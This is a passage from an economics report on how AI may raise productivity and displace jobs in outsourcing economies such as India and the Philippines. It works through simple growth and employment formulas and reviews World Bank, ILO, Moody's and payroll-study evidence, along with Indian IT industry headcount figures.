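Suppose an outsourcing industry makes up 8 percent of a country's GDP. AI affects half of its work and makes that half 15 percent more productive, as in the customer-support study:

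*0.08 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent of GDP*

GDP ends up 0.6 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, but this is a one-time gain, not a 0.6 percentage point increase in annual growth. If the industry takes five years to adopt the tools, annual growth is about 0.12 percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its previous rate. That would be very hard to detect in an economy growing by 4 or 5 percent a year, so the gain could be real even though Moody's found no clear illustration of higher productivity.

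The calculation assumes that everyone who could use AI does so and gets the full 15 percent. It also assumes that any workers the industry no longer needs find equally productive jobs, that export prices do not fall, and that AI changes nothing in the rest of the economy. The next table shows the results with some of the numbers changed.

| Assumption | Gain, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.60 |
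| AI does or assists only 40 percent of the work it could | 0.24 |
| The saving is 13 percent, not 15 | 0.52 |
| Foreign clients take half the gain through lower prices | 0.30, measured as national income |
| AI improves and the gain doubles to 30 percent | 1.20 |

The 13 percent figure corrects a small inaccuracy in the original example. The rule uses the saving in cost, and a worker who produces 15 percent more per hour needs about 13 percent less time for the same output. The saving is smaller still if non-labour costs such as offices and software don't fall.

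Prices matter more for exporters. If American clients know that AI has made support cheaper, they can demand lower fees when they renew their contracts. Philippine agents would still resolve more problems per hour, but part of the benefit would go to the clients, so the country's income would rise by less than its output.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Total factor productivity compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, instead of labour alone. Researchers who used similar methods but more optimistic assumptions got larger gains. They disagree with Acemoglu mainly about how much work AI will affect and how much it will save, and both answers change as the technology improves.

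The rule also covers only cost savings on existing work, not new products or scientific discoveries. The World Bank points out that the largest effects of earlier general-purpose technologies often came from later inventions they made possible, as when computing led to the smartphone.

Fuller models let workers and investment move between industries. A World Bank team built one for Poland and found that AI could raise GDP meaningfully, mostly through productivity. The size of the gain depended on how soon firms adopted AI, and some of the losses from delay were permanent.

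National statistics offer only tentative confirmation so far. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in February 2026 that AI had pushed American labour productivity 2.2 percent above a January 2020 forecast. Much else happened in those six years, including a pandemic, so the gap alone can't show that AI was the cause.

### Why the World Bank expects smaller gains in emerging markets

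The World Bank applied the same approach to 52 countries. One of its charts shows six published estimates of how much AI will add to total factor productivity each year, adjusted for each country group's exposure to AI and use of it. The expected gains in advanced economies are more than twice those in emerging and developing ones.

Lower adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the difference and lower exposure for one-third. Exposure depends on what people do for a living, which usually changes slowly. Adoption can change much faster, though poor access to computing capacity, networks and skills may hold it back.

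The chart also shows how AI could affect potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating. In advanced economies, AI would raise average annual potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 percent to between 1.3 and 3.6 percent, a gain of up to 2.4 percentage points. In emerging and developing economies, the most optimistic scenario raises it from 4.1 to 4.9 percent, a gain of 0.8 points.

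The gap between the two groups is more believable than any single estimate. For advanced economies alone, the highest estimate of AI's contribution is 24 times the lowest. The highest is also hard to take literally because it is an average for a decade that is more than two-thirds over.

The calculation assumes adoption is the same in every industry, but the World Bank's own survey finds it highest in information technology, communications and professional services. A country with a large outsourcing industry could therefore gain more than its income level suggests.

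In a World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, managers thought AI would most likely let them produce 11 percent more with the same workforce in three years' time. American managers expected 7 percent. The experience with programmers is a reason not to treat these expectations as measurements. Firms in the six countries currently use AI less intensively than American firms. On average, 10 percent of them use AI agents or automate processes with AI, compared with 24 percent in America.

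### Selling to the AI boom

A country can also profit from AI, as Malaysia does, by supplying what the AI industry needs, such as chips, electronic parts, minerals and data-centre services.

In July 2026 Moody's Analytics, the group's forecasting business, called the world economy "K-shaped" because "some countries and industries race ahead while others fall behind", as quoted by Outlook Business (2026). It credited the AI boom with a surge in data-centre investment, in exports from Asia's technology-heavy economies and in share prices, all of which can happen without office workers getting more done in an hour.

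Having a place in the AI industry also does not guarantee fast growth. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Global Economy Slowing Down, India To Lose A Step Too* (2026), Moody's Analytics expected the American economy to grow by only 2 percent in both 2026 and 2027, below its potential of 2.5 percent. It expected China's growth to slow from 4.6 percent to 4.2 percent. AI demand was offsetting other problems, including war and trade disputes.

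The IMF drew a similar distinction in its July forecast. War was hurting energy importers and vulnerable economies, while demand for AI was helping countries in the global technology supply chain, according to Portugal Global's *Global Economy in Crosscurrents of War and Technology* (2026).

Goods used to build and run AI systems made up about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 and nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025, according to the World Bank. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Mexico and Thailand are among the world's 20 largest exporters of such goods, but not among the 20 countries where internet users are most likely to use ChatGPT.

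Supplying the AI boom can also raise productivity, for instance when a Malaysian electronics factory installs better machines to meet its orders. But the extra income depends on foreign technology companies continuing to spend. Data centres bring in a lot of investment, but economists disagree about how many jobs they create, and much of the money may go straight back abroad to pay for imported chips.

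Even in the United States, most of the early boost seems to have come from spending. In a May 2026 presentation, Moody's Analytics (2026) attributed about half a percentage point of US economic growth to AI, all of it from investment and the effect of higher share prices on people's wealth. In February, the firm forecast that AI would also raise American productivity growth, though not beyond its historical range, and compared the likely effect to that of the internet boom of the late 1990s.

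On the supply side of the boom, India is one of the ten largest recipients of foreign investment in data centres, but neither India nor the Philippines is among the five developing countries that export the most AI-related goods. Moody's Ratings' remark about productivity concerned the two countries' software and outsourcing industries, where productivity gains have to come from using AI. New data centres in India would raise investment but would not show that its programmers or support agents had become more productive.

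## When higher productivity costs jobs

If Indian programmers and Philippine support agents become more productive, their employers can sell more work with the same staff, or the same amount with fewer people. Moody's said that AI could raise productivity and displace jobs, and both can happen in the same country in the same year. The number of jobs lost, if any, depends on how much more work customers buy.

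### How demand sets the number of jobs

The number of workers an industry needs is its output divided by its output per worker:

*employment = output ÷ output per worker*

A support centre that resolves 20,000 problems a day, at 20 per agent, needs 1,000 agents. If AI lets each agent resolve 23, a 15 percent rise like the one in the customer-support study, the centre needs only 870 agents for the same work. It keeps all 1,000 busy only if customers bring it 23,000 problems a day.

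Higher productivity can create some of that extra demand by making the service cheaper. The price elasticity of demand, written here as e, is roughly the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1 percent.

The effect on jobs follows in four steps if labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and firms pass on the whole saving to customers:

1. AI multiplies output per worker by A. For a rise of 15 percent, A is 1.15.
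2. Each unit of output now takes 1/A as much labour, so its price falls to 1/A of the old price. With A at 1.15, that is a cut of 13 percent.
3. If e is the same at every price, demand is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Output is therefore multiplied by A^e.
4. Employment is output divided by output per worker, so it is multiplied by A^e ÷ A, which equals A^(e − 1).

| Elasticity (e) | Output, A = 1.15 | Employment, A = 1.15 | Employment, A = 2 |
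|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −13% | −50% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% | −29% |
| 1 | +15% | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | +23% | +7% | +41% |

Worker productivity is the same throughout each column, but employment may fall or rise. In this simple case, only e determines the direction, and better AI makes the change larger.

This is also why exposure scores can't predict job losses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that its exposure measures leave out how demand responds when AI makes a service cheaper.

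The elasticity probably differs a great deal between outsourced services. An airline doesn't get more calls about lost luggage because answering them costs less, although it might extend its call centre's opening hours. But many companies would commission more software if it cost less, so programming is more likely to have an elasticity above 1.

Executives' forecasts offer a rough hint for the wider economy. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for the ILO, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Output would then be about 0.7 percent higher, which gives an elasticity of about 0.5 in the simple formula. Employees surveyed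 at the same time expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent. Neither group was forecasting specifically for outsourcing firms.

### Where the formula fails

Labour is never the only cost. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of a support centre's costs, and offices, software and equipment make up the rest. A 15 percent rise in productivity then cuts the total cost by only about 8 percent. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment falls by about 2 percent, whereas it would rise by 7 percent if wages were the only cost. The centre would need an elasticity of about 1.7 to keep all its staff.

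Firms may also keep part of the saving as profit. If labour is the only cost but the firm passes on only half the saving through lower prices, jobs again fall at an elasticity of 1.5, this time by about 4 percent.

The price of AI itself seems to matter less. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, found that the American businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. Stevens warns that this figure measures substitution within firms, not total demand for labour, which could still rise.

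Competition can make the elasticity look higher than it is. If one firm in Manila adopts AI before its rivals, it can undercut them, win their contracts and hire more people. Once its rivals have the same tools, prices fall across the industry, and the firm gains only from growth in the whole market. Early adopters could therefore add jobs while the industry loses them.

The elasticity of demand can also change as AI improves. A client offered a 13 percent discount may find plenty of extra work to send, but after a 90 percent discount it may run out of work to send because its customers have no more questions.

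Finally, the formula covers only one industry. People who save money on a service can spend it on something else, which creates jobs in other industries. The World Bank expects AI to raise real incomes and demand in this way, but no one has measured the full effect. An exporting country may get only a small part of the gain. If an American insurer pays less for support from Manila, the saving goes first to the insurer's owners and customers, who do most of their spending in the United States.

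### What foreign clients can do

A foreign client whose outsourcing contract employs 1,000 agents in Manila, for example, can respond to AI by asking the outsourcing firm for lower prices, doing the work at home with AI, or sending more work abroad.

If the client sends the same number of problems and demands the whole saving, the contract needs 870 agents and its value falls by 13 percent.

If the client instead uses AI in the United States to answer half the calls, the contract needs only 500 agents, or about 435 if AI also makes those agents 15 percent more productive. The Philippines loses the jobs, while the productivity gain from automating calls goes to the client and appears in American statistics.

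Output per agent in Manila could even fall, because the client would probably automate the easy calls and send only the harder ones there. In a telemarketing experiment that Merola and colleagues describe, AI found potential customers and people did the persuading. Stronger agents performed better, but weaker ones could end up with a higher share of difficult cases.

The World Bank says multinational companies can easily move automated tasks across borders, and it found that hiring in South Asia had slowed more at globally connected firms. The ILO has warned that disruption may reach developing economies before productivity gains do, because of their weaker digital access and differences in how people work.

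In the hopeful case, AI leads companies to send more work abroad. It is making communication cheaper, and the World Bank suggests that good machine translation could let countries export more kinds of services. For example, a centre in Manila could answer customers in Korean. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040. Cross-border digital services have already grown rapidly, although nobody has established that AI is the cause.

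AI translation could also hurt the Philippines. Fluent English is one of the country's advantages in this business, and it is worth less if agents in cheaper countries can use AI to write equally well.

### Jobs lost without layoffs

Displacement includes several different losses, and some of them are much easier to see than others.

| Kind of loss | What happens | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
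| Layoffs | A firm dismisses people because AI does their work | Redundancy notices, unemployment claims |
| Slower hiring | A firm does not replace everyone who leaves | Hiring rates, total staff |
| Lost entry-level posts | A firm keeps experienced staff but takes on fewer beginners | Employment by age |
| Jobs never created | A firm grows without the staff it would once have needed, or a client never opens an office | Only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened |

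Firms with high staff turnover may need few layoffs. If 300 of the 1,000 agents leave every year and AI reduces the centre's staffing needs to 870, the centre can hire 170 people instead of 300 and dismiss nobody. Total employment falls by 13 percent, but hiring falls by 43 percent. The people who lose out are applicants, who are not counted in redundancy figures.

The tool in the customer-support study helped beginners most, but it worked alongside a person. If AI handles the simple requests by itself, it takes away the work from which beginners used to learn. The economist J.C. Punongbayan warns in The Straits Times that the Philippine industry could end up demanding experienced workers while making it harder for beginners to gain experience. He recommends paid apprenticeships and supervised moves into harder work.

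Jobs that are never created matter most where good jobs are already scarce. The World Bank points to Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have positioned themselves as regional exporters of services. In some countries in their region, youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent, and it is concentrated among educated people. If foreign clients need fewer offices there, graduates lose a route into work even though no existing jobs are cut.

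### What would count as a clear sign

Measuring how many jobs AI has displaced requires an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without it. An industry's total employment cannot provide that estimate.

Suppose demand for a country's outsourcing grows by 8 percent in a year for reasons unrelated to AI. Without AI, an industry with 1,000 workers would grow to 1,080. If AI also raises productivity by 15 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, the industry ends the year with about 1,007. Official figures would show a small increase, although the industry has about 73 fewer jobs than it would have had without AI.

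It is just as easy to attribute job losses to AI when they have another cause. If demand falls by 7 percent because of a recession abroad, the industry shrinks to 930 even if AI has no effect. Punongbayan notes that American proposals to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad could make clients postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. That would look much like automation in employment figures. Neither growth nor a slowdown in Philippine outsourcing jobs is therefore enough to show whether AI has displaced workers.

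Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without AI by comparing exposed workers with similar workers whose jobs AI affects less, or firms that use AI with firms that don't. Evidence of displacement would be fairly clear if employment in exposed jobs fell behind after employers adopted AI, the gap was widest where they used AI most, and other factors didn't explain it. Evidence of a productivity gain would be similarly clear if value added per hour rose faster at firms that adopted AI than at non-adopters where it had previously grown at the same rate.

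Each comparison has weaknesses. Firms that adopt AI early are often better managed and would have grown faster anyway. Firms that don't use AI may lose customers to those that do, which makes employment look healthier at the adopters than it is across the industry.

Even a good comparison can be out of date by the time researchers publish it. METR, the research organisation that ran the experiments with programmers, tracks AI progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. foxphilip describes the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time a person needs, and find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

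The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. A labour survey published a year after its interviews would therefore describe the effects of AI that could handle tasks only a tenth as long as those AI could handle by the time of publication.

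Employment will not change as fast as METR's measure. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and an employer usually needs a tool that works more than half the time. Firms also need time to change contracts and procedures. But the measure shows why the lack of an effect on jobs in 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence about 2027, especially for programmers.

### Job adverts and employment across countries

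The broadest comparison of displacement in rich and poorer countries uses online job adverts from 84 economies, half of them high-income, between 2021 and 2025. The study, by Huang and colleagues and reported by the World Bank, estimates how adverts for jobs that AI can more easily replace changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Such adverts fell sharply in high-income countries. In low- and middle-income countries, the estimated effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The World Bank attributes the difference to these countries' lower adoption of AI and lack of the conditions that favour it.

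This only partly supports Moody's finding that displacement is not yet clearly visible, because job adverts measure employers' intentions and miss much of the hiring in countries where people find work through relatives or at the factory gate. The World Bank acknowledges that its data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries.

The World Bank reports some displacement in business process outsourcing and information technology, and in countries where more firms use AI. A study of Chinese job adverts from 2018 to 2024 found displacement, especially in entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and jobs for highly educated people, and in larger and richer cities. Other research on China, which Merola and colleagues cite, found that firms mostly reorganised tasks instead of cutting staff. Both findings could be true, since a firm can stop advertising some jobs while keeping its existing staff.

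Another World Bank chart seems more encouraging. It divides industries into four groups by exposure to AI and shows how each group's share of employment changed over ten years. In both richer and poorer countries, the least exposed group's share fell by about 4 percentage points, while the most exposed group's share rose by 1 to 2.5 points.

However, the figures cover 2012 to 2023, so nearly all of the change happened before ChatGPT. They show people moving from work such as farming into services, as happens in most growing economies, and are not evidence that AI creates jobs. If anything, they make displacement harder to see, because an industry that was already expanding can lose many potential jobs to AI and still grow.

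The ILO estimated that 22.9 percent of workers in South-East Asia, nearly 80 million people, had jobs exposed to generative AI in 2025. Only a small proportion were in the most exposed occupations, and the ILO found no evidence of large-scale job losses. That finding does not rule out losses in Philippine outsourcing, which employs only a small share of the region's workers.

### Time saved without more output

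Merola and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Moody's, from research mostly on richer countries. They found that large-scale displacement remained limited and that the time workers save had not yet produced measurably higher output.

A Korean survey offers one explanation. Suh and Oh asked 5,512 workers about generative AI, and 51.8 percent used it for their jobs. Users saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent of hours across the whole workforce. But workers who saved more time did not report producing much more. They spent some of the saved time on leisure at work and some on other tasks.

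Danish workers reported saving about 3 percent of their hours from using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked such reports to official records and found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours within two years of ChatGPT's release. In the survey of executives, about 70 percent of firms used AI, yet more than 80 percent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

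If workers keep the time AI saves them, employers have no reason to cut staff. This is probably less true in outsourcing. A call centre records how long each agent spends on every call, and its clients may pay by the call, so managers can quickly notice saved time and use it. Productivity could therefore rise, and jobs be lost, earlier in outsourcing than in the average office.

Demand for freelance work can change quickly because clients buy one task at a time and can stop hiring without notice. Merola and colleagues cite studies of online platforms where demand for routine writing and translation fell significantly after generative AI spread, while demand for machine-learning skills rose. An outsourcing contract that lasts several years falls somewhere between freelance work and ordinary employment in how quickly work can be cut.

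In the United States, the Budget Lab at Yale University has found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment. It used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn reached the same result after allowing for other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations. The Straits Times reported that Yale's June 2026 assessment also found no clear relationship between AI use and unemployment.

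### The gap among young Americans

The best-known evidence of displacement concerns a group too small to affect those totals. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment by age.

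Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. The exposed jobs therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

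The Stanford lab's results are compatible with Yale's. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the lab's sample, and just over half of them worked in exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be less than 1 percent of total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves found no widespread displacement.

Most of the gap came from slower hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among young people in the least exposed jobs. Basic pay did not diverge much, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

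Several findings suggest that AI is a cause of the decline in young people's employment. Their employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The decline was steepest in states where people use AI most. It persisted when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs, and the estimate barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

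Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate brings. AI may do less to replace what people learn through years of practice, and may even make that knowledge more valuable.

Other details point away from AI, or at least make its share uncertain:

- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose education the pandemic disrupted. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young people's employment diverged by 18 percentage points. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9. In a second sample the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, if AI replaces what colleges teach.
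- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic and were losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. By November 2022 they had returned roughly to their old position, so a simple return to normal should have stopped there. It continued for more than three years.
- **National data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in a large government survey, which could not distinguish it from zero. In professional, information and financial services, though, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points.

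Other researchers disagree about the cause. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with those that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same difference between age groups, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll data.

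Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI. Their study shows an employment gap, timing consistent with displacement by AI, and partial evidence linking the gap to AI use, but it does not rule out other explanations. The evidence is this limited even in a country with monthly records on millions of workers, and most emerging markets have no comparable data.

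The American gap is also a poor forecast for India or the Philippines. Young Americans have lost ground in occupations including customer service and software development, and SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that older workers in the same jobs held steady or gained. American companies send these kinds of jobs abroad. A support job that moves from Ohio to Manila counts as a loss in American payroll data and a gain in the Philippines. Offshoring could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in occupations that people can't do remotely.

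## What the figures show for India

India's software and outsourcing industry is still growing and adding jobs, so Moody's had good reason to see no clear displacement there. But some kinds of workers are doing worse, and the World Bank has concluded that generative AI is already slowing hiring in South Asia.

### What the industry earns and how it charges

The latest totals come from *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), a February release by the trade association Nasscom. Nasscom estimated the industry's revenue at $315 billion for the financial year ending in March 2026, up 6.1 percent from the year before. Exports accounted for $246 billion of that. IT services was the largest part at $149 billion, followed by engineering and research at $63 billion and business process outsourcing at $59 billion. Software products and hardware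 made up the rest.

The industry added 135,000 jobs that year, bringing its workforce to 5.95 million, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. The newspaper also reported that Nasscom raised its revenue estimate for the previous year from $283 billion to $297 billion. That revision is almost as large as a year's growth, so small changes in these totals mean little.

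NITI Aayog's *India’s Technology Services* (2026) puts the industry's share of GDP at nearly 7 percent. The think tank seems to have divided revenue by GDP, so the industry's share of value added must be smaller.

Many contracts pay an outsourcing firm for its workers' time. Suppose 100 engineers each bill 160 hours a month at $30 an hour, which comes to $480,000, and AI then reduces the hours needed by 20 percent. What happens to the firm's revenue depends on the contract:

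| Contract | Monthly revenue after AI | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the hour | $384,000 | The client |
| Fixed price for the project | $480,000 until renewal | The outsourcing firm |
| Payment per result, such as each problem solved | $480,000 if the price per result holds | The outsourcing firm, until the client bargains the price down |

A firm that bills by the hour and uses AI well loses a fifth of its income unless it finds more work. NITI Aayog says the industry is moving from billable hours to payment for results, which would let firms keep more of the gain from AI for a while.

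The 20 percent saving in the example is realistic. NITI Aayog's October 2025 roadmap for jobs cites an analysis of more than 35 client pilot projects by the consulting firm BCG, which found that AI improved productivity across the whole software development process by 10 to 20 percent. The gain could reach 50 to 60 percent for simple applications, but it was below 10 percent for running networks and infrastructure.

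Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists pressure on prices and productivity from AI among the causes of weak demand, along with economic uncertainty and geopolitics. So far the largest firms have protected their profits. In July–September 2026, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the biggest, kept its operating margin at 24 percent, and Infosys kept its margin at 21 percent. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, attributes this partly to productivity measures based on AI.

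### Headcount at the largest firms

The five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The improvement looks large mainly because 2025 was so weak. TCS decided that year to lay off nearly 20,000 people, its largest layoffs ever.

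The next table covers the four best-known companies. The fifth, Tech Mahindra, added 1,928 people in July–September, its first increase in a year.

| Company | Staff at end of September 2026 | Change since June | Graduate hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 | 10,000 in the quarter; expects 25,000 in the year |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 | 8,000 in six months; target of 20,000 for the year |
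| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 | 6,136 in the quarter |
| Wipro | – | Large fall | 1,000 so far; aims for at least 7,500 in the year |

TCS's headcount has now grown for three quarters in a row. (The headline of Dhruvaraj (2026), *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, gives a slightly higher figure than the article's text, which matches Business Standard's figure.) But some of the new staff may not be working for clients yet. The company's finance chief told analysts that TCS had invested in a larger "bench" (employees waiting for a project) and had hired more subcontractors to fill short-term gaps.

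Infosys hired thousands of graduates but ended September with only 551 more employees than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Most of its recruits replaced people who had left, so a large graduate intake doesn't show that a company is growing.

HCLTech shows the risk of reading too much into one quarter. Its workforce shrank by 3,292 between April and June while its profit rose (webindia123, *HCLTech's workforce declines by 3,292 in the April-June quarter*, 2026), which is what displacement by AI might look like. Three months later, the company had more than made up the loss and employed a record number of people (Free Press Journal, *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter*, 2026).

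The job figures are worse over a longer period. The top companies had 5 to 6 percent fewer employees than in 2023, according to Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), a Chinese page that carries a translated Financial Times article. Technology job openings in June 2026 were 17 percent lower than a year earlier. The page also mentions a union's estimate that the American software company Oracle dismissed about 10,000 workers in India.

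However, 2023 is a misleading baseline. According to NITI Aayog, Indian technology services had grown by 11 to 13 percent a year between 2020 and 2022, as the pandemic pushed clients online. Firms that had hired for that rate of growth would have needed fewer people afterwards even without ChatGPT.

### Graduates and mid-career staff

Most of the public worry in India is about "freshers", people hired straight from college. India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer of them as AI changes the skills that employers want, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026). People in the industry told CNA that this could later leave the sector short of experienced workers.

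The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, argued in a white paper that AI could take over junior employees' routine tasks even where their jobs survive, according to webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). Rajesh Varrier, who chairs the Indian business of the IT services company Cognizant, is more optimistic, as the title of Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026) indicates. Varrier speaks for an employer that wants graduates to keep applying, but the hiring plans of TCS and Infosys do suggest that entry-level jobs will continue for now.

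Pokharna (2026), in *AI and the vanishing first job*, reports that 11.2 percent of Indian graduates were unemployed in 2025, compared with 3.1 percent of the whole labour force. These figures show how much harm a fall in graduate hiring could do, but they are not evidence that AI has caused one. Pokharna describes the graduate job market as already fragile before AI arrived.

Mid-career staff get less attention but may be worse off. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms were laying off more people than they were replacing, particularly among workers with 5 to 12 years' experience. The affected jobs were in application maintenance, manual software testing, infrastructure support and simpler technical support. Sharma said AI was reducing the need for this routine work. Hiring for specialised work in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity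 and engineering was growing by about 16 percent a year, while IT hiring overall had fallen by 3 percent.

Sharma's account differs from the American payroll data, in which only young workers lost ground. The Indian pattern is still plausible. A tester with ten years' experience costs much more than a graduate, and if most of that experience is in work AI can now do, the employer has little reason to pay extra for it. But Sharma is one observer, and a staffing company deals with only part of the market. No Indian study tracks the same firms' payrolls by age and occupation, as the American one does, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed.

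### The World Bank's study of South Asian job adverts

The World Development Report has a box whose title begins "GenAI is already affecting jobs in South Asia", which seems to contradict Moody's directly. The World Bank based the box on online job adverts from 2020 to 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. The sample covers 196,202 firms that had been hiring before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

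The researchers measured how exposed the firms' work was to AI and compared adverts before and after ChatGPT's release. They also divided the firms into three groups: South Asian branches of foreign multinationals, local firms that already had foreign customers, and local firms without any.

The estimated 1.6 percent fall in job adverts is the effect of "an interquartile range increase in AI exposure", according to the note under the chart. This means that if the sample is ranked from least to most exposed, adverts three-quarters of the way along fell by 1.6 percent relative to adverts one-quarter of the way along. The main text of the box leaves this out, so a reader could easily take 1.6 percent for the fall in all hiring.

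The effect was larger at firms with stronger international connections, which the World Bank attributes to multinationals' freedom to move automated tasks abroad. It thinks suppliers to foreign companies may face the same pressure to a lesser degree. Local firms slowed their hiring less, perhaps because they have been slower to adopt AI.

The same chapter reports that generative AI has reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20 percent in the most exposed white-collar occupations, where AI can readily replace people. This is compatible with the much smaller earlier figure, which describes a typical difference in exposure across the sample rather than a few occupations at the extreme.

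A 20 percent fall in listings can mean a much smaller fall in jobs. At Infosys, 12.7 percent of IT services staff left voluntarily in the year to September. If a firm with that departure rate replaced only four-fifths of the people who left, its workforce would shrink by about 2.5 percent in a year.

The World Bank's claim that AI caused the slowdown has some support, but part of the estimated effect could be due to the end of the pandemic boom in technology spending. The box includes no estimate of how much. Comparing more and less exposed work rules out causes that affected all hiring equally, and the larger effect at multinationals fits with foreign head offices adopting AI first. But ChatGPT appeared just as the boom was ending, and the occupations most exposed to AI include many that had boomed. If the end of the boom caused the slowdown, multinational technology employers would also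 have cut back most.

The estimate could also be too low now, because the adverts run only to 2025. The box covers South Asia as a whole and gives no separate figure for India, by far the region's largest economy.

### Jobs that moved or appeared elsewhere

Headcount at the big outsourcing companies excludes staff at the hundreds of multinationals that run their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, for work such as software, finance and research. If an American bank moves a project from TCS to its own office in Hyderabad, TCS may cut jobs without reducing total employment in India.

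Nasscom names these centres, along with engineering and research, as the drivers of the industry's growth. That helps explain how the industry's workforce grew by 2.3 percent while the largest IT firms still employed fewer people than in 2023. According to NITI Aayog's roadmap, about 70 percent of new centres rank AI and machine learning among the three skills they most want.

This and the World Bank's finding that multinationals' branches slowed their hiring most can both be right, because the World Bank compared work more exposed to AI with work less exposed to it. A bank's Hyderabad office, for example, can advertise fewer jobs for testers and still grow by hiring engineers.

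Exports also rose, from $233 billion to $246 billion in the year to March 2026, a gain of 5.6 percent, according to Business Standard. Foreign clients have not taken back enough work from India for it to show in the totals.

Some of the industry's new revenue comes from AI. Nasscom estimated the industry's AI revenue at $10–12 billion, or 3 to 4 percent of the total. TCS reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), which warns that companies define such revenue differently. Some AI revenue probably replaces revenue from older work. If a client cancels a testing contract and buys an AI testing service from the same firm, the firm's AI revenue rises, but its total revenue may fall.

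Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026) describes a study, apparently by the bank Nomura, that produced this ratio. The ratio probably leaves out jobs that firms decided not to fill. The article also says employers now prefer people who already have AI skills to graduates they would have to train. The new jobs may therefore do little for the people who lost the old ones.

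AI may also be bringing call-centre work to India. According to NITI Aayog, software that translates speech or softens accents has made it easier for workers in India to serve customers abroad, and large customer-service companies say they are moving jobs there from richer countries and from places closer to their clients.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

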